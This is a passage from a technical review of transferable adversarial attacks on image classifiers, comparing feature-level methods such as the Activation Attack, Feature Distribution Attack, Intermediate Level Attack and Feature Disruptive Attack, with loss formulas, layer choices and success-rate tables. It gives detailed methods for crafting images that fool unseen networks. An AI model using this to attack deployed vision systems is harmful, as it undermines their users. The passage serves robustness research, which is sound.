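The loss contains no label, so the attack can produce a chosen wrong answer on another network only if three conditions hold. Small pixel changes must be able to move the source image's features into the target class's region. The victim must have learned features similar to the surrogate's, so that disturbing them in the surrogate also disturbs them in the victim. The two feature spaces must also arrange the classes similarly, so that the direction from "dog" to "plane" in the surrogate also leads to "plane" in the victim. Inkawhich and colleagues considered this plausible for networks trained on data from the same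 distribution, but acknowledged that nobody can know for certain whether two models have learned similar features. An untargeted attack has weaker requirements because it can move the features into the region of any wrong class.

### Four measures of success

The study reports four percentages and assumes that both networks classify every image correctly before the attack. Two of the percentages are attack success rates over all the adversarial images. The error rate is the share that the victim network misclassifies, and the targeted success rate is the share that it classifies as the target label.

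The other two are conditional. With $f_s$ for the surrogate's answer, $f_v$ for the victim's, $y$ for the correct label and $t$ for the target, they are

$$\text{untargeted transfer rate} = \frac{\#\{f_s \neq y \text{ and } f_v \neq y\}}{\#\{f_s \neq y\}}$$

$$\text{targeted transfer rate} = \frac{\#\{f_s = t \text{ and } f_v = t\}}{\#\{f_s = t\}}$$

where $\#$ counts images. The targeted transfer rate thus ignores every image that failed to reach the target on the surrogate.

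This can be misleading. Suppose two attacks each produce 1,000 images. With the first attack, the surrogate gives the target label to only 50 images, and the victim gives it to 20 of those 50 and to none of the rest. The targeted transfer rate is 40%, but the targeted success rate is 2%. With the second attack, the surrogate gives the target label to all 1,000 images and the victim gives it to 100, so both rates are 10%. The first attack's transfer rate is four times as high, but it fools the victim as intended only a fifth as often.

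The conditional rates matter for an attacker who can make only a few attempts, since that attacker can test the images on the surrogate and submit only those that worked there. The first attack is better for this attacker, as long as 50 usable images are enough.

### Strong on ten classes, weak on a thousand

The strongest of the three baselines was the targeted version of the momentum attack, which aims at the output label. The table compares it with the Activation Attack from the best layer. The victim is ResNet-50, and the budget is 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 18 out of 255. DenseNet-121 is a deep convolutional network, and VGG19 is an older, shallower one.

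| Surrogate and attack | Error (%) | Untargeted transfer rate (%) | Targeted success (%) | Targeted transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121: momentum | 84.1 | 84.3 | 42.5 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121: Activation Attack | 91.5 | 91.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19: momentum | 76.2 | 76.8 | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19: Activation Attack | 80.8 | 81.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
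| ImageNet, DenseNet-121: momentum | 47.8 | 47.8 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121: Activation Attack | 80.6 | 81.8 | 2.57 | 8.63 |

The CIFAR-10 result is strong because ResNet-50 gave the target label to 75.1% of the images, while random guessing among the ten classes would do so only about 10% of the time. The error rate of 91.5% is about the same as random guessing would give.

On ImageNet the attack still caused many more errors than the baseline, 80.6% against 47.8%, but targeted success rose only from 2.25% to 2.57%, a difference of about 48 images in a sample of 15,000. The gain looks much larger in the targeted transfer rate, which covers only the images that the surrogate gave the target label, and which rose from 2.25% to 8.63%. Every image in that rate's numerator also counts toward targeted success, so the surrogate gave the target label to at most 2.57/8.63, or about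 30%, of all the images. The Activation Attack therefore usually missed its target even on the surrogate.

Inkawhich and colleagues attributed the drop to the lower accuracy of their ImageNet models, which misclassified about a quarter of ordinary test images, compared with 5% to 7% for the CIFAR-10 models. They suggested that less accurate networks may have similar directions to a nearby decision boundary but different overall layouts of the classes, which would explain why the attacks caused many untargeted errors but few targeted ones.

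### Choosing the layer

The researchers ran the full attack separately at layers spread throughout each surrogate. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 gave the best results at layer 21, which their supplement lists as the last before the classification layer. VGG19 did best at layer 6, near the middle. Some other layers gave much weaker attacks.

The curve of attack success against layer depth kept the same shape when the researchers changed the victim network. An attacker can therefore find the best layer by testing on a second network of their own, then use that layer to attack an unknown network. However, the best layer depended on the data. On ImageNet, early and middle layers of DenseNet-121 worked better than late ones, and the figures above come from layer 7.

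To find out why some layers transfer better, Inkawhich and colleagues measured how well each layer separates the classes. In a layer that separates them well, the average angle between the features of two images is small when the images are from the same class and large when they are from different classes. Both of the best CIFAR-10 layers separated the classes well, but no layer of the ImageNet network did. Poor separation would hurt this attack in particular, because moving toward one image of a class may not lead into a large region of that class.

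They also measured how far the attack moved each image, both in pixel space and along the two directions in which the clean data vary most. Attacking the layers that transferred well tended to move images less in pixel space but more along those two directions.

Neither measurement reliably identifies the best layer. The layer with the widest gap between the two angles was not always the one that transferred best, and layer 21 of DenseNet-121 did not produce the largest movement along the two main directions. The paper says that none of these results is "absolutely conclusive" and recommends using them only to make informed guesses that avoid testing every layer. The results come from two surrogates on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, which is hardly enough to support a stronger claim.

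### The trouble with a single guide image

Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, reran the Activation Attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same budget but twenty steps. They used four networks, each as surrogate for the other three. The Activation Attack had a lower targeted success rate than the momentum attack in all twelve pairings. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, for example, the rates were 1.78% and 2.44%. But the Activation Attack had the higher targeted transfer rate in eight of the twelve pairings, as in the invented example.

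Gao and colleagues blame the Euclidean distance. A convolutional layer keeps a rough map of where things are in the picture, and the distance compares two such maps position by position, so a dog on the left and a dog on the right count as far apart. Choosing the furthest guide image makes this worse, because it favours images whose objects are in a different place from the source's. The optimiser then uses much of its small budget to move features around the map.

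Their remedy is to compare statistics that don't depend on position. The simpler version matches the mean and variance of each channel, one of the two-dimensional maps in the layer's output. The more complex version treats the features at each position as a sample from a distribution, and compares the two samples using the similarities between pairs of positions. This second version raised targeted success from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 to 6.08%, more than three times the Activation Attack's rate but still low.

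The choice of target class affected success more than the choice of distance. When Gao and colleagues targeted the class the network ranked second for the original image, the same method succeeded 38.0% of the time and the Activation Attack 18.9%. The better method's success rate fell to 1.74% when they targeted the lowest-ranked of the thousand classes. Targeted success rates therefore mean little unless we know how the researchers chose the targets.

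On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues found that targeting deeper layers of DenseNet-121 gave better transfer, whereas Inkawhich and colleagues had found early and middle layers better. The two studies used different target classes and numbers of steps, and Gao and colleagues compared layers mostly using their own loss functions. The best layer may therefore depend on the attack as well as on the network and the data.

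### The Feature Distribution Attack

In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) replaced the guide image with a learned model of a whole class's features at a given layer. For layer $l$ and class $c$, they trained a small network $g_{l,c}$ with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. It takes the surrogate's features at that layer and outputs the probability that they come from an image of class $c$. The surrogate's weights stay fixed.

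The Feature Distribution Attack then looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the image's features most typical of the target class $t$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ g_{l,t}\left(\phi_l(x + \delta)\right)$$

The attacker backpropagates through the small network and the surrogate's early layers, and updates the image with momentum as before. The target is now a region of feature space instead of a point, so the attacker can move the image's features into whichever part of the region is easiest to reach.

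Two variants add a push away from the starting point. One also lowers the probability of the source's own class. The other rewards distance from the original features:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ g_{l,t}\left(\phi_l(x+\delta)\right) + \eta\,\frac{\|\phi_l(x+\delta) - \phi_l(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_l(x)\|_2}$$

The extra term helped considerably even though its weight $\eta$ was only one millionth, probably because the momentum update rescales every gradient to the same size. Once the small network assigns the target class a probability close to one, its own gradient nearly vanishes, so even a tiny second term can determine the direction of the update.

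Most of the experiments covered ten ImageNet classes, among them "goose", "cannon" and "parachute", because the method needs a separate small network for every class at every layer. For the best layer of DenseNet-121 and of ResNet-50, the researchers then trained all 1,000. These are the results with random target classes, ten steps and a budget of 16 out of 255:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50: error (%) | Targeted success (%) | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121: error (%) | Targeted success (%) |
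|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, aimed at the label | 45.5 | 2.2 | 44.3 | 2.9 |
| Feature Distribution Attack | 64.3 | 18.1 | 56.4 | 12.6 |
| with a push away from the source class | 91.9 | 23.4 | 87.3 | 15.9 |
| with a push away from the original features | 81.7 | 30.9 | 82.6 | 24.3 |

Targeted success from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 rose to 30.9%, compared with 2.57% for the Activation Attack on the same pair of architectures with a slightly larger budget. This undermines the earlier explanation for the poor ImageNet results, that the two networks arrange their classes too differently for targeted transfer. If that were the reason, a better description of the target class in one network would not have helped so much. The Activation Attack's main weakness seems to have been its use of a single guide image.

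Success also depended on the surrogate. In the ten-class tests, the average targeted success rate was 34% using the best layer of DenseNet-121, 18% using that of ResNet-50, and only 2.3% using that of VGG19. Inkawhich and colleagues found that VGG19 separated the classes much less well. They measured separation by counting the small perturbation steps needed to make a layer's classifier 99.9% confident of another class, then subtracting the number needed for the image's own class.

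They also hypothesized that early layers may not yet have formed the concept of a class, while the last layers may process it in ways peculiar to one network. The best layer should then lie where this network-specific processing begins. To test this, they compared the small classifiers' predictions at each layer with the surrogate's final output. In all three surrogates, agreement began to rise sharply just after the best layer. This fits the hypothesis, but three surrogates provide only limited evidence.

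*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) later extended the attack to several layers at once and added the usual loss on the output label. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the one-layer version with smaller auxiliary networks succeeded 19.4% of the time. Adding only the output loss raised this to 40.3%, and using five layers as well raised it to 57.9%. The output layer therefore contains information that helps transfer, even though aiming at it alone had worked badly.

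### Too few steps for the baseline

All of these comparisons ran the label-based baseline for ten or twenty steps, which Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) showed in *On Success and Simplicity* is far too few for a targeted attack. They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with one that maximises the target class's raw score. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that score is $p_t - 1$, where $p_t$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class. As $p_t$ approaches 1, this gradient vanishes and the attack stalls. With the raw-score loss, the gradient is constant.

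They combined this loss with momentum and with small random changes to the image's size and position at each step. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, targeted success was 17.2% after 20 steps and 43.7% after 300. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it rose from 29.3% to 72.5%. The attack needs no extra training or guide images. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which also allows 300 steps, targeted attacks now exceed 80% success on some victim models.

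Zhao and colleagues compared their raw-score attack with the four-layer Feature Distribution Attack only on images that started as random noise and had no perturbation budget, because the code for the older attack was not public. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the raw-score attack succeeded 84.1% of the time, plain cross-entropy 69.3%, and the Feature Distribution Attack 65.8%. The early advantage of feature-guided attacks thus came partly from stopping the competing attacks after too few iterations, and it does not show that targeting middle layers works better when the attacker has time to run more.

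### Does transfer show that networks share representations?

Inkawhich and colleagues took the success of the Activation Attack as evidence that networks of different design learn similar features, and that disturbing a feature in one network disturbs the same feature in others. However, all four of their measures use only labels. A victim could give the target label because its whole representation has moved toward the guide's, or because the attack has changed a few features that strongly affect the decision.

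In the study of the Feature Distribution Attack, Inkawhich and colleagues used small classifiers trained on each network's features to measure how much an attack on one network raised the probability of the target class at each layer of another. Attacks from the best layers raised it throughout the victim, by up to about 80 percentage points when the surrogate was DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 and about 40 when it was VGG19. The label-based attack had its largest effect in the surrogate's last layers, and this effect did not necessarily carry over to the victim's last layers. These measurements are better evidence than labels alone, but they show only that the victim's features came to look like the target class to a small classifier. The features could do so without resembling those of any particular image in detail.

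Other studies support the inference more directly. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann report CKA scores typically above 0.75 between the middle layers of the networks they attacked, and think this partly explains the high transfer. In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) found that late features in pairs of small digit classifiers were strongly linearly correlated, even when the networks' weights were far apart. When they trained pairs to weaken this correlation, attacks transferred less.

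However, a high CKA on ordinary images does not guarantee that images with matching features in one network will also match in another. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained two copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. On ordinary images, the CKA between their last hidden layers was 0.967. For each photograph, the researchers then altered random noise until it had nearly the same features as the photograph in the first network. When they gave the photographs and the matched images to the second network, the CKA between its two sets of features was only 0.605, and 0.562 with the networks' roles reversed. For two adversarially trained copies, the corresponding scores were about 0.94.

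Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, ran the test that comes closest to the original claim. They altered each of 990 photographs to match the last hidden features of each of ten guide images in ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255. They then passed the 9,900 altered images through twelve other networks and, in each network, measured the cosine similarity between the altered image's features and the guide's. Each comparison used features from a single network, so it was not affected by the mismatch of neurons between networks.

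| Cosine similarity to the guide image in the victim | Standard ResNet-50 as surrogate | Slightly robust ResNet-50 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 0.066 | 0.195 |

The slightly robust surrogate was adversarially trained with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.1, a thirtieth of the radius that Engstrom and colleagues used. It gave closer copies in all twelve victims. Copies from a surrogate trained at the full radius of 3 were not as close, perhaps because such a network ignores many of the features that ordinary networks use.

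The similarity scores are hard to compare between victims because Springer and colleagues give no score for unaltered pairs of images, and two unrelated images may already have fairly similar features in some networks. The differences between surrogates are easier to interpret, and plots of the features agree with them. Altered images with the same guide clustered clearly in the victims when the surrogate was slightly robust, but mostly did not when it was standard.

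Yet a standard ResNet-50 works well as a surrogate for attacks on labels. With the raw-score loss and 300 steps, Springer and colleagues made VGG16 give the target label 40.0% of the time, although copied features reached a similarity of only 0.333 on that network. They conclude that targeted transfer between ordinary networks may depend on a slight overlap in features, or on a few shared features that are especially easy to disturb. The two results come from different attacks, so they do not prove this explanation for any single image. But they show that a high targeted success rate is not enough evidence that two networks represent images in much the same way.

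## Enlarging a perturbation's effect at a middle layer

Feature copying needs something to copy, either a guide image or a learned model of a target class. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs neither, and can simply try to move the image's features as far as possible from where they started. Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), did this at many layers at once by adding two terms to the label loss:

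$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) + \lambda\sum_l \left\|T(\phi_l(x')) - T(\phi_l(x))\right\|_2 + \eta\, S(x'-x)$$

The function $T$ replaces each activation with the square root of its size, keeping the sign, so that a few large activations do not dominate the distance. The term $S$ is large when neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, so it favours smooth perturbations, which convolutional filters are less likely to average away.

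Zhou and colleagues reasoned that the gradient of the label loss shrinks as it passes back through a deep network, while a distance measured at a middle layer gives a stronger signal. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255, their attack made Inception-v4 misclassify 77.9% of images, compared with 52.7% for the momentum attack and 32.3% for plain iteration. With the shallower VGG16 as the surrogate, it did slightly worse than plain iteration against Inception-v4. They note that gradients in VGG16 are already several orders of magnitude larger than in deeper networks. When they tested the attack's two terms separately, the feature distance helped mainly against ordinary models, and the smoothness term helped against adversarially trained ones.

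A distance has no direction, however. An image's features may move a long way along directions that the later layers largely ignore.

### The Intermediate Level Attack

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, take the direction from a finished adversarial example. Such an example may fool only the surrogate model it was made on, but it still transfers far better than random noise, so they use the change it causes in the features as a rough guide to a direction that would work on other networks.

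The attacker first runs an ordinary attack, such as ten steps of I-FGSM, and obtains an image $x^{base}$. The change it causes at layer $l$ is the guide direction $v$, and a new candidate image $x'$ causes a change $u$:

$$v = \phi_l(x^{base}) - \phi_l(x), \qquad u = \phi_l(x') - \phi_l(x)$$

The attacker then goes back to the clean image and takes ten more gradient-sign steps to maximise

$$u \cdot v$$

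Since $v$ is fixed, this is the same as maximising $u \cdot v / \|v\|$, the length of the projection of $u$ onto the guide direction. Huang and colleagues call this objective the projection loss, or ILAP. The surrogate's later layers affect the result only through $v$.

A perturbation that already changes most pixels by the full budget $\epsilon$ cannot become much larger in pixel space. The method works on features instead, because two perturbations of the same size in pixel space may have very different effects at a middle layer.

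The second variant, the flexible loss or ILAF, separates the size of the change from its direction:

$$\alpha\,\frac{\|u\|}{\|v\|} + \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The first term rewards a large change in any direction, and the second is the cosine of the angle between the change and the guide. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the layer has only two features and the finished adversarial example changes them by $v = (3, 4)$, a change of length 5. The second search can reach three other changes within the pixel budget:

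| Change $u$ | Length | Cosine with $v$ | Projection onto $v$ | ILAF, $\alpha = 0.1$ | ILAF, $\alpha = 0.5$ | ILAF, $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.6, 4.8) | 6.00 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.12 | 1.60 | 4.60 |
| (8, 4) | 8.94 | 0.89 | 8 | 1.07 | 1.79 | 6.26 |
| (12, −4) | 12.65 | 0.32 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.58 | 7.91 |

The projection loss selects (8, 4), which points slightly away from the guide but is a larger change. It does not select (12, −4), the longest of the three, because most of that vector's length is perpendicular to the guide. The flexible loss can select any of the three, depending on $\alpha$.

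Huang and colleagues gained little from tuning $\alpha$. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, victims' error rates were 1.1 or 1.2 percentage points higher under the best flexible loss than under the best projection loss, and the best $\alpha$ was different for each model. They therefore used the projection loss for their main experiments.

### How much the second search helps

Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of an ordinary attack with 10 steps of the same attack followed by 10 steps of projection. They measured error rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 0.015 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 4 out of 255. The networks misclassify about 5% of unaltered images.

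| Error rate (%) | ResNet-18 (surrogate) | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 96.7 | 55.6 | 54.2 | 41.4 |
| I-FGSM, then projection | 92.4 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| Momentum | 94.3 | 66.2 | 64.9 | 54.9 |
| Momentum, then projection | 88.7 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 62.3 |

Projection makes the attack weaker on the surrogate model but stronger on every victim model. Without projection, the momentum attack transfers better than the plain iterative attack, but it gives a worse guide direction for projection.

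On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues applied projection to stronger starting attacks, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 0.06. Projection raised Inception-v4's error rate from 78.5% to 83.7% when they started from their own reimplementation of the attack by Zhou and colleagues, and from 49.8% to 73.3% when they started from an attack that randomly resizes the image at each step.

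### Choosing a layer without the victim

Huang and colleagues choose the layer using only the surrogate. They run the attack once for each candidate layer. For each resulting image, they compute the ratio $\|u_k\| / \|v_k\|$ at every layer $k$ of the surrogate, which is the size of the new change relative to the original one. The ratio usually peaks at the layer the attack targeted, but attacks on the last layers produce no clear peak. They choose the latest layer for which the attack still produces one.

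For ResNet-18, this was the third of its four main blocks. With I-FGSM as the starting attack, the rule also selected the best layer for SENet-18 and DenseNet-121, or one with results within half a percentage point of the best. For GoogLeNet, it selected a layer much later than the best one, and the results were up to 1.3 percentage points worse.

*Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, used shared representations to explain which layer is best to attack. The researchers proposed that networks learn similar simple features in their early layers and diverge at some depth, so the attacker should target the last layer whose features other networks also have. As evidence, they attacked each of 256 channels in one layer of ResNet-18 separately. The attacks transferred better to GoogLeNet when the channel's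 activations varied more across the dataset. The researchers took high variation as a sign that a channel carries information other networks share, but they did not compare the two networks' features directly.

To estimate the best direction for transfer, Huang and colleagues (2019) built perturbations that fooled all four of their CIFAR-10 networks. The change caused by I-FGSM pointed closer to this direction at deeper layers. Their attack improved when they guided it with the all-network perturbations instead of I-FGSM's, mostly at early layers, where I-FGSM's had been the worst guide.

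The last layer is not the best target, although this implies that it should be. The projection loss treats the boundary between right and wrong answers as a flat surface perpendicular to the guide. This becomes accurate for the surrogate near its output, because its last layer is linear, but Huang and colleagues suspect that it fits other networks less well. To test this, they added three layers near the end of ResNet-18, with or without nonlinear activations between them. With the activations, transfer fell off less sharply at the late layers. This agrees with their explanation, though they tested only one architecture.

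### Learning the direction from many steps

The Intermediate Level Attack uses only the last image from the first search. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, found that this image is often not the best choice. Without projection, running I-FGSM for longer improved transfer between two CIFAR-100 networks, VGG-19 and a wide ResNet. With projection, transfer peaked when the first search ran for about ten steps, then declined. Li and colleagues suggest that the later images are more closely fitted to the surrogate.

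Their method uses every step. Let $v_t$ be the change in features after step $t$ and $\ell_t$ the surrogate's label loss at that point. They look for a direction $w$ along which the change in features predicts the loss:

$$\min_w\ \sum_{t=0}^{p}\left(w \cdot v_t - \ell_t\right)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

This is ridge regression, in which the second term keeps the weights small. The attacker can compute the exact solution by inverting a matrix with one row per step. This matrix is small because a search has perhaps ten steps, whereas a layer may have many thousands of features. The second search then maximises $u \cdot w$ instead of $u \cdot v$. If only one step is available, $w$ points the same way as $v$ and the method reduces to the Intermediate Level Attack.

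The regression itself seems to matter little. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction of $w$ approaches a weighted sum, $\sum_t \ell_t v_t$, which gives more weight to steps with higher loss. On CIFAR-100, the best finite value of $\lambda$ gave an average success rate of 79.55%, compared with 79.38% for the weighted sum. Small values of $\lambda$, which fit the losses most closely, did worse. The benefit appears to come mostly from combining several directions. Li and colleagues used the weighted sum in their main experiments, after scaling each $v_t$ to the same length.

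On ImageNet they used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averaged the success rate over ten victims, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Average success rate (%) | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.3 | 41.1 | 55.3 |
| Intermediate Level Attack | 56.5 | 79.7 | 94.9 |
| Direction from all steps | 60.4 | 81.6 | 95.1 |

Most of the gain over I-FGSM comes from the projection. The better direction adds about four percentage points at the smallest budget and almost nothing at the largest. Li and colleagues also found that directions from momentum worked less well than those from plain iteration, as on CIFAR-10. Combining directions from I-FGSM and PGD raised the average to 62.8% at the smallest budget.

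### Perturbation decay

Both methods first find a direction and then search for a large change along it. This second step can drift away from the direction. In the numerical example, the projection loss ranked (8, 4) above (3.6, 4.8), although the latter points exactly along the guide. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) show in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* that this ranking can be a mistake.

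The surrogate was a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. The victim was another VGG-19 with the same early layers, so any perturbed input produced the same feature change in both networks. The Intermediate Level Attack produced feature changes with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 to the guide. A smaller change exactly along the guide gave a higher label loss on the victim than these did. Among changes with similar projections onto the guide, those that deviated further from its direction gave a lower loss.

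The attacker cannot simply stretch the guide, because no image within the pixel budget may produce the stretched version. Li and colleagues therefore merge the two searches into one. With $h$ for the layers after layer $l$, they solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\left(h\left(\phi_l(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\left(\phi_l(x+\delta) - \phi_l(x)\right)\right),\ y\right)$$

During the search, the surrogate's later layers receive only $1/\gamma$ of the change the image causes. If $\gamma = 2$ and the image changes the features by (6, 8), the later layers receive a change of (3, 4). To raise the loss, the attacker has to find an image whose change is harmful even at half its size. The finished image then causes the full change, which is twice as large and in the same direction. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary attack.

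The shrunken features exist only inside the surrogate during the search. The attacker still submits an altered image, so this remains a feature-guided attack.

Li and colleagues also offer a gradient-based explanation. After some steps of an ordinary attack, the surrogate assigns a very high probability to a wrong class while the victim may not, and the two networks' gradients point in increasingly different directions. Shrinking the change keeps the surrogate's predictions less extreme and closer to the victim's. In ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, perturbation decay kept the gradients better aligned after the first 20 steps, and its success rate after 100 steps was four percentage points higher than I-FGSM's.

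On ImageNet they used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 8 out of 255 and 100 steps. The table includes the attack with random resizing and ILA++, a later version of the 2020 method:

| Attack success rate (%) | I-FGSM | Random resizing | ILA++ | Perturbation decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | 38.2 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 84.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.2 | 90.3 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 64.7 |
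| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 4.4 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| Average over 13 victims | 22.4 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 57.1 |

Random resizing, which uses no hidden features, matched ILA++ on average. Perturbation decay did better than both, and combining it with random resizing raised the average success rate to 63.2%. But against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it succeeded only 11.4% of the time, compared with 9.1% for I-FGSM. The papers use different perturbation budgets, victim models and numbers of steps, so a fair ranking needs a common protocol such as Wang and colleagues'.

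The choice of layer mattered much less than in the earlier attacks. When Li and colleagues applied the decay at different depths of ResNet-50, each of the first eleven positions, starting with the first layer, gave an average success rate above 53%. If success depended on finding the depth at which networks stop sharing features, as the 2018 paper proposed, the position should have made more difference.

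### The Feature Disruptive Attack

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack*, try to weaken the features that are strong in the clean image and strengthen those that are weak. Their method uses neither a guide direction nor a label. The Feature Distribution Attack has the same abbreviation but a different aim.

At each position in a convolutional layer, the attacker averages the clean image's activations over all channels. Activations above this average form a set $A_l$, which Ganeshan and colleagues assume to support the network's current answer, and those below it form a set $B_l$. The sets stay fixed while the attacker maximises

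$$\sum_l \left(\log\left\|\phi_l(x')_{B_l}\right\|_2 - \log\left\|\phi_l(x')_{A_l}\right\|_2\right)$$

over layers throughout the network. For example, suppose that four channels have activations of 8, 2, 1 and 1 at some position. Their average is 3, so the first belongs to $A_l$ and the rest to $B_l$. At that position alone, the ratio of the two lengths is $\sqrt{6}/8$, or about 0.31. If the attack changes the activations to 2, 4, 4 and 2, the ratio becomes $6/2 = 3$. The formula rewards this reversal whatever label results. Being above average is only a rough sign that a feature matters, and later attacks estimate each feature's importance from gradients instead.

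### What label-based attacks leave intact

Ganeshan and colleagues designed the attack after finding that a network's features often still describe the original picture well after a label-based attack. They showed this with feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match a given set of activations. *Supplementary for FDA* (2019) describes how they smoothed the gradients during this search to make the results recognisable.

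"FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack" reconstructed images from the features of a clean image, the same image after a PGD attack on its label, and the same image after the Feature Disruptive Attack. In VGG-16 and in a late layer of Inception-v3, the reconstruction after PGD looked much like the clean one, even though the network now gave a wrong label. After the Feature Disruptive Attack, reconstructions from the late layers showed no recognisable trace of the original. The PGD result agrees with the neuron counts of Sabour and colleagues, who found that most of the active neurons in the convolutional layers stayed active after a label-based attack.

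The inversions show only a few chosen pictures, and the results are less uniform when distances are measured over 1,000 images. With a budget of 8 out of 255, PGD moved the features just before ResNet-152's class scores by a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) of 0.49, while the Feature Disruptive Attack moved them by 0.81. On Inception-v3, the distances were closer, at 0.51 and 0.55. With a budget of 16, a version of PGD that aims at the least likely class moved these features slightly further than the Feature Disruptive Attack in two of the five networks.

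An experiment on image captions provides stronger evidence. The captioning system Show-and-Tell uses a copy of Inception-v3 that its developers had trained further for two million steps. Ganeshan and colleagues built their images on the original Inception-v3 with a budget of 8 and gave them to the captioner. They scored its output with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people:

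| Input to the captioner | CIDEr score |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 103.2 |
| PGD on the label | 48.0 |
| Momentum attack on the label | 49.2 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 4.9 |
| White noise | 2.8 |

After a label-based attack, the features still held enough information to produce captions with nearly half the original score, whereas after the Feature Disruptive Attack, the captions were almost as poor as those for noise. However, the captioner's network is derived directly from the surrogate, so transfer is much easier here than to a network trained separately.

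Ganeshan and colleagues also used the class scores to record where the network had ranked the new label before each attack and where it ranked the original label afterwards. On Inception-v3 with a budget of 4, untargeted PGD typically produced a label that had already ranked fairly high, at 62nd of 1,000 on average. PGD aimed at the least likely class produced labels that had ranked much lower, at 599th on average, but the original label fell only to 92nd. The Feature Disruptive Attack produced labels that had ranked 550th on average, and it also pushed the original label down to 669th.

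The extra damage does not bring a matching gain in transfer. With a budget of 16 and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the Feature Disruptive Attack changed Inception-v3's answer for 56.6% of images, compared with 32.5% for PGD and 61% for the momentum attack. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it changed Inception-v3's answer for 90.9% of images, compared with 90% for momentum, and that of the newer network PNASNet for 85.3%, compared with 88%. An attack can thus remove nearly all recognisable content from the surrogate's late features and still transfer no better than one that targets only the label.

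## Weighting features by their importance

The Feature Disruptive Attack uses the size of an activation as a sign of whether it supports the network's answer. The gradient of the correct label's score with respect to the activation is a more direct measure. To reduce the score, the attacker should lower activations with a positive gradient and raise those with a negative one. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) built the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) on this idea in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*.

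A classifier learns to use any signal that improves its accuracy, including faint patterns that people would not notice. Attacks that weight features by importance are based on the hypothesis that features describing the object itself, such as a dog's muzzle, matter to every accurate classifier, while the remaining features are noise that only some networks rely on. If so, an attack that disturbs all features equally wastes part of its perturbation budget on this noise, and an attack that concentrates on the object's features should transfer better.

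### Averaging gradients over masked copies

The gradient on a single image mixes both kinds of feature. To separate them, Wang, Guo and colleagues make $N$ copies of the clean image $x$ and set each pixel of each copy to zero with probability $p_d$. With $M_n$ for the $n$-th random mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, and $s_y$ for the surrogate's raw score for the correct label, the weights are

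$$w = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial s_y(x \odot M_n)}{\partial \phi_l(x \odot M_n)}$$

where $C$ is the Euclidean length of the sum. The attacker computes $w$ once, then uses the momentum update to solve

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ w \cdot \phi_l(x')$$

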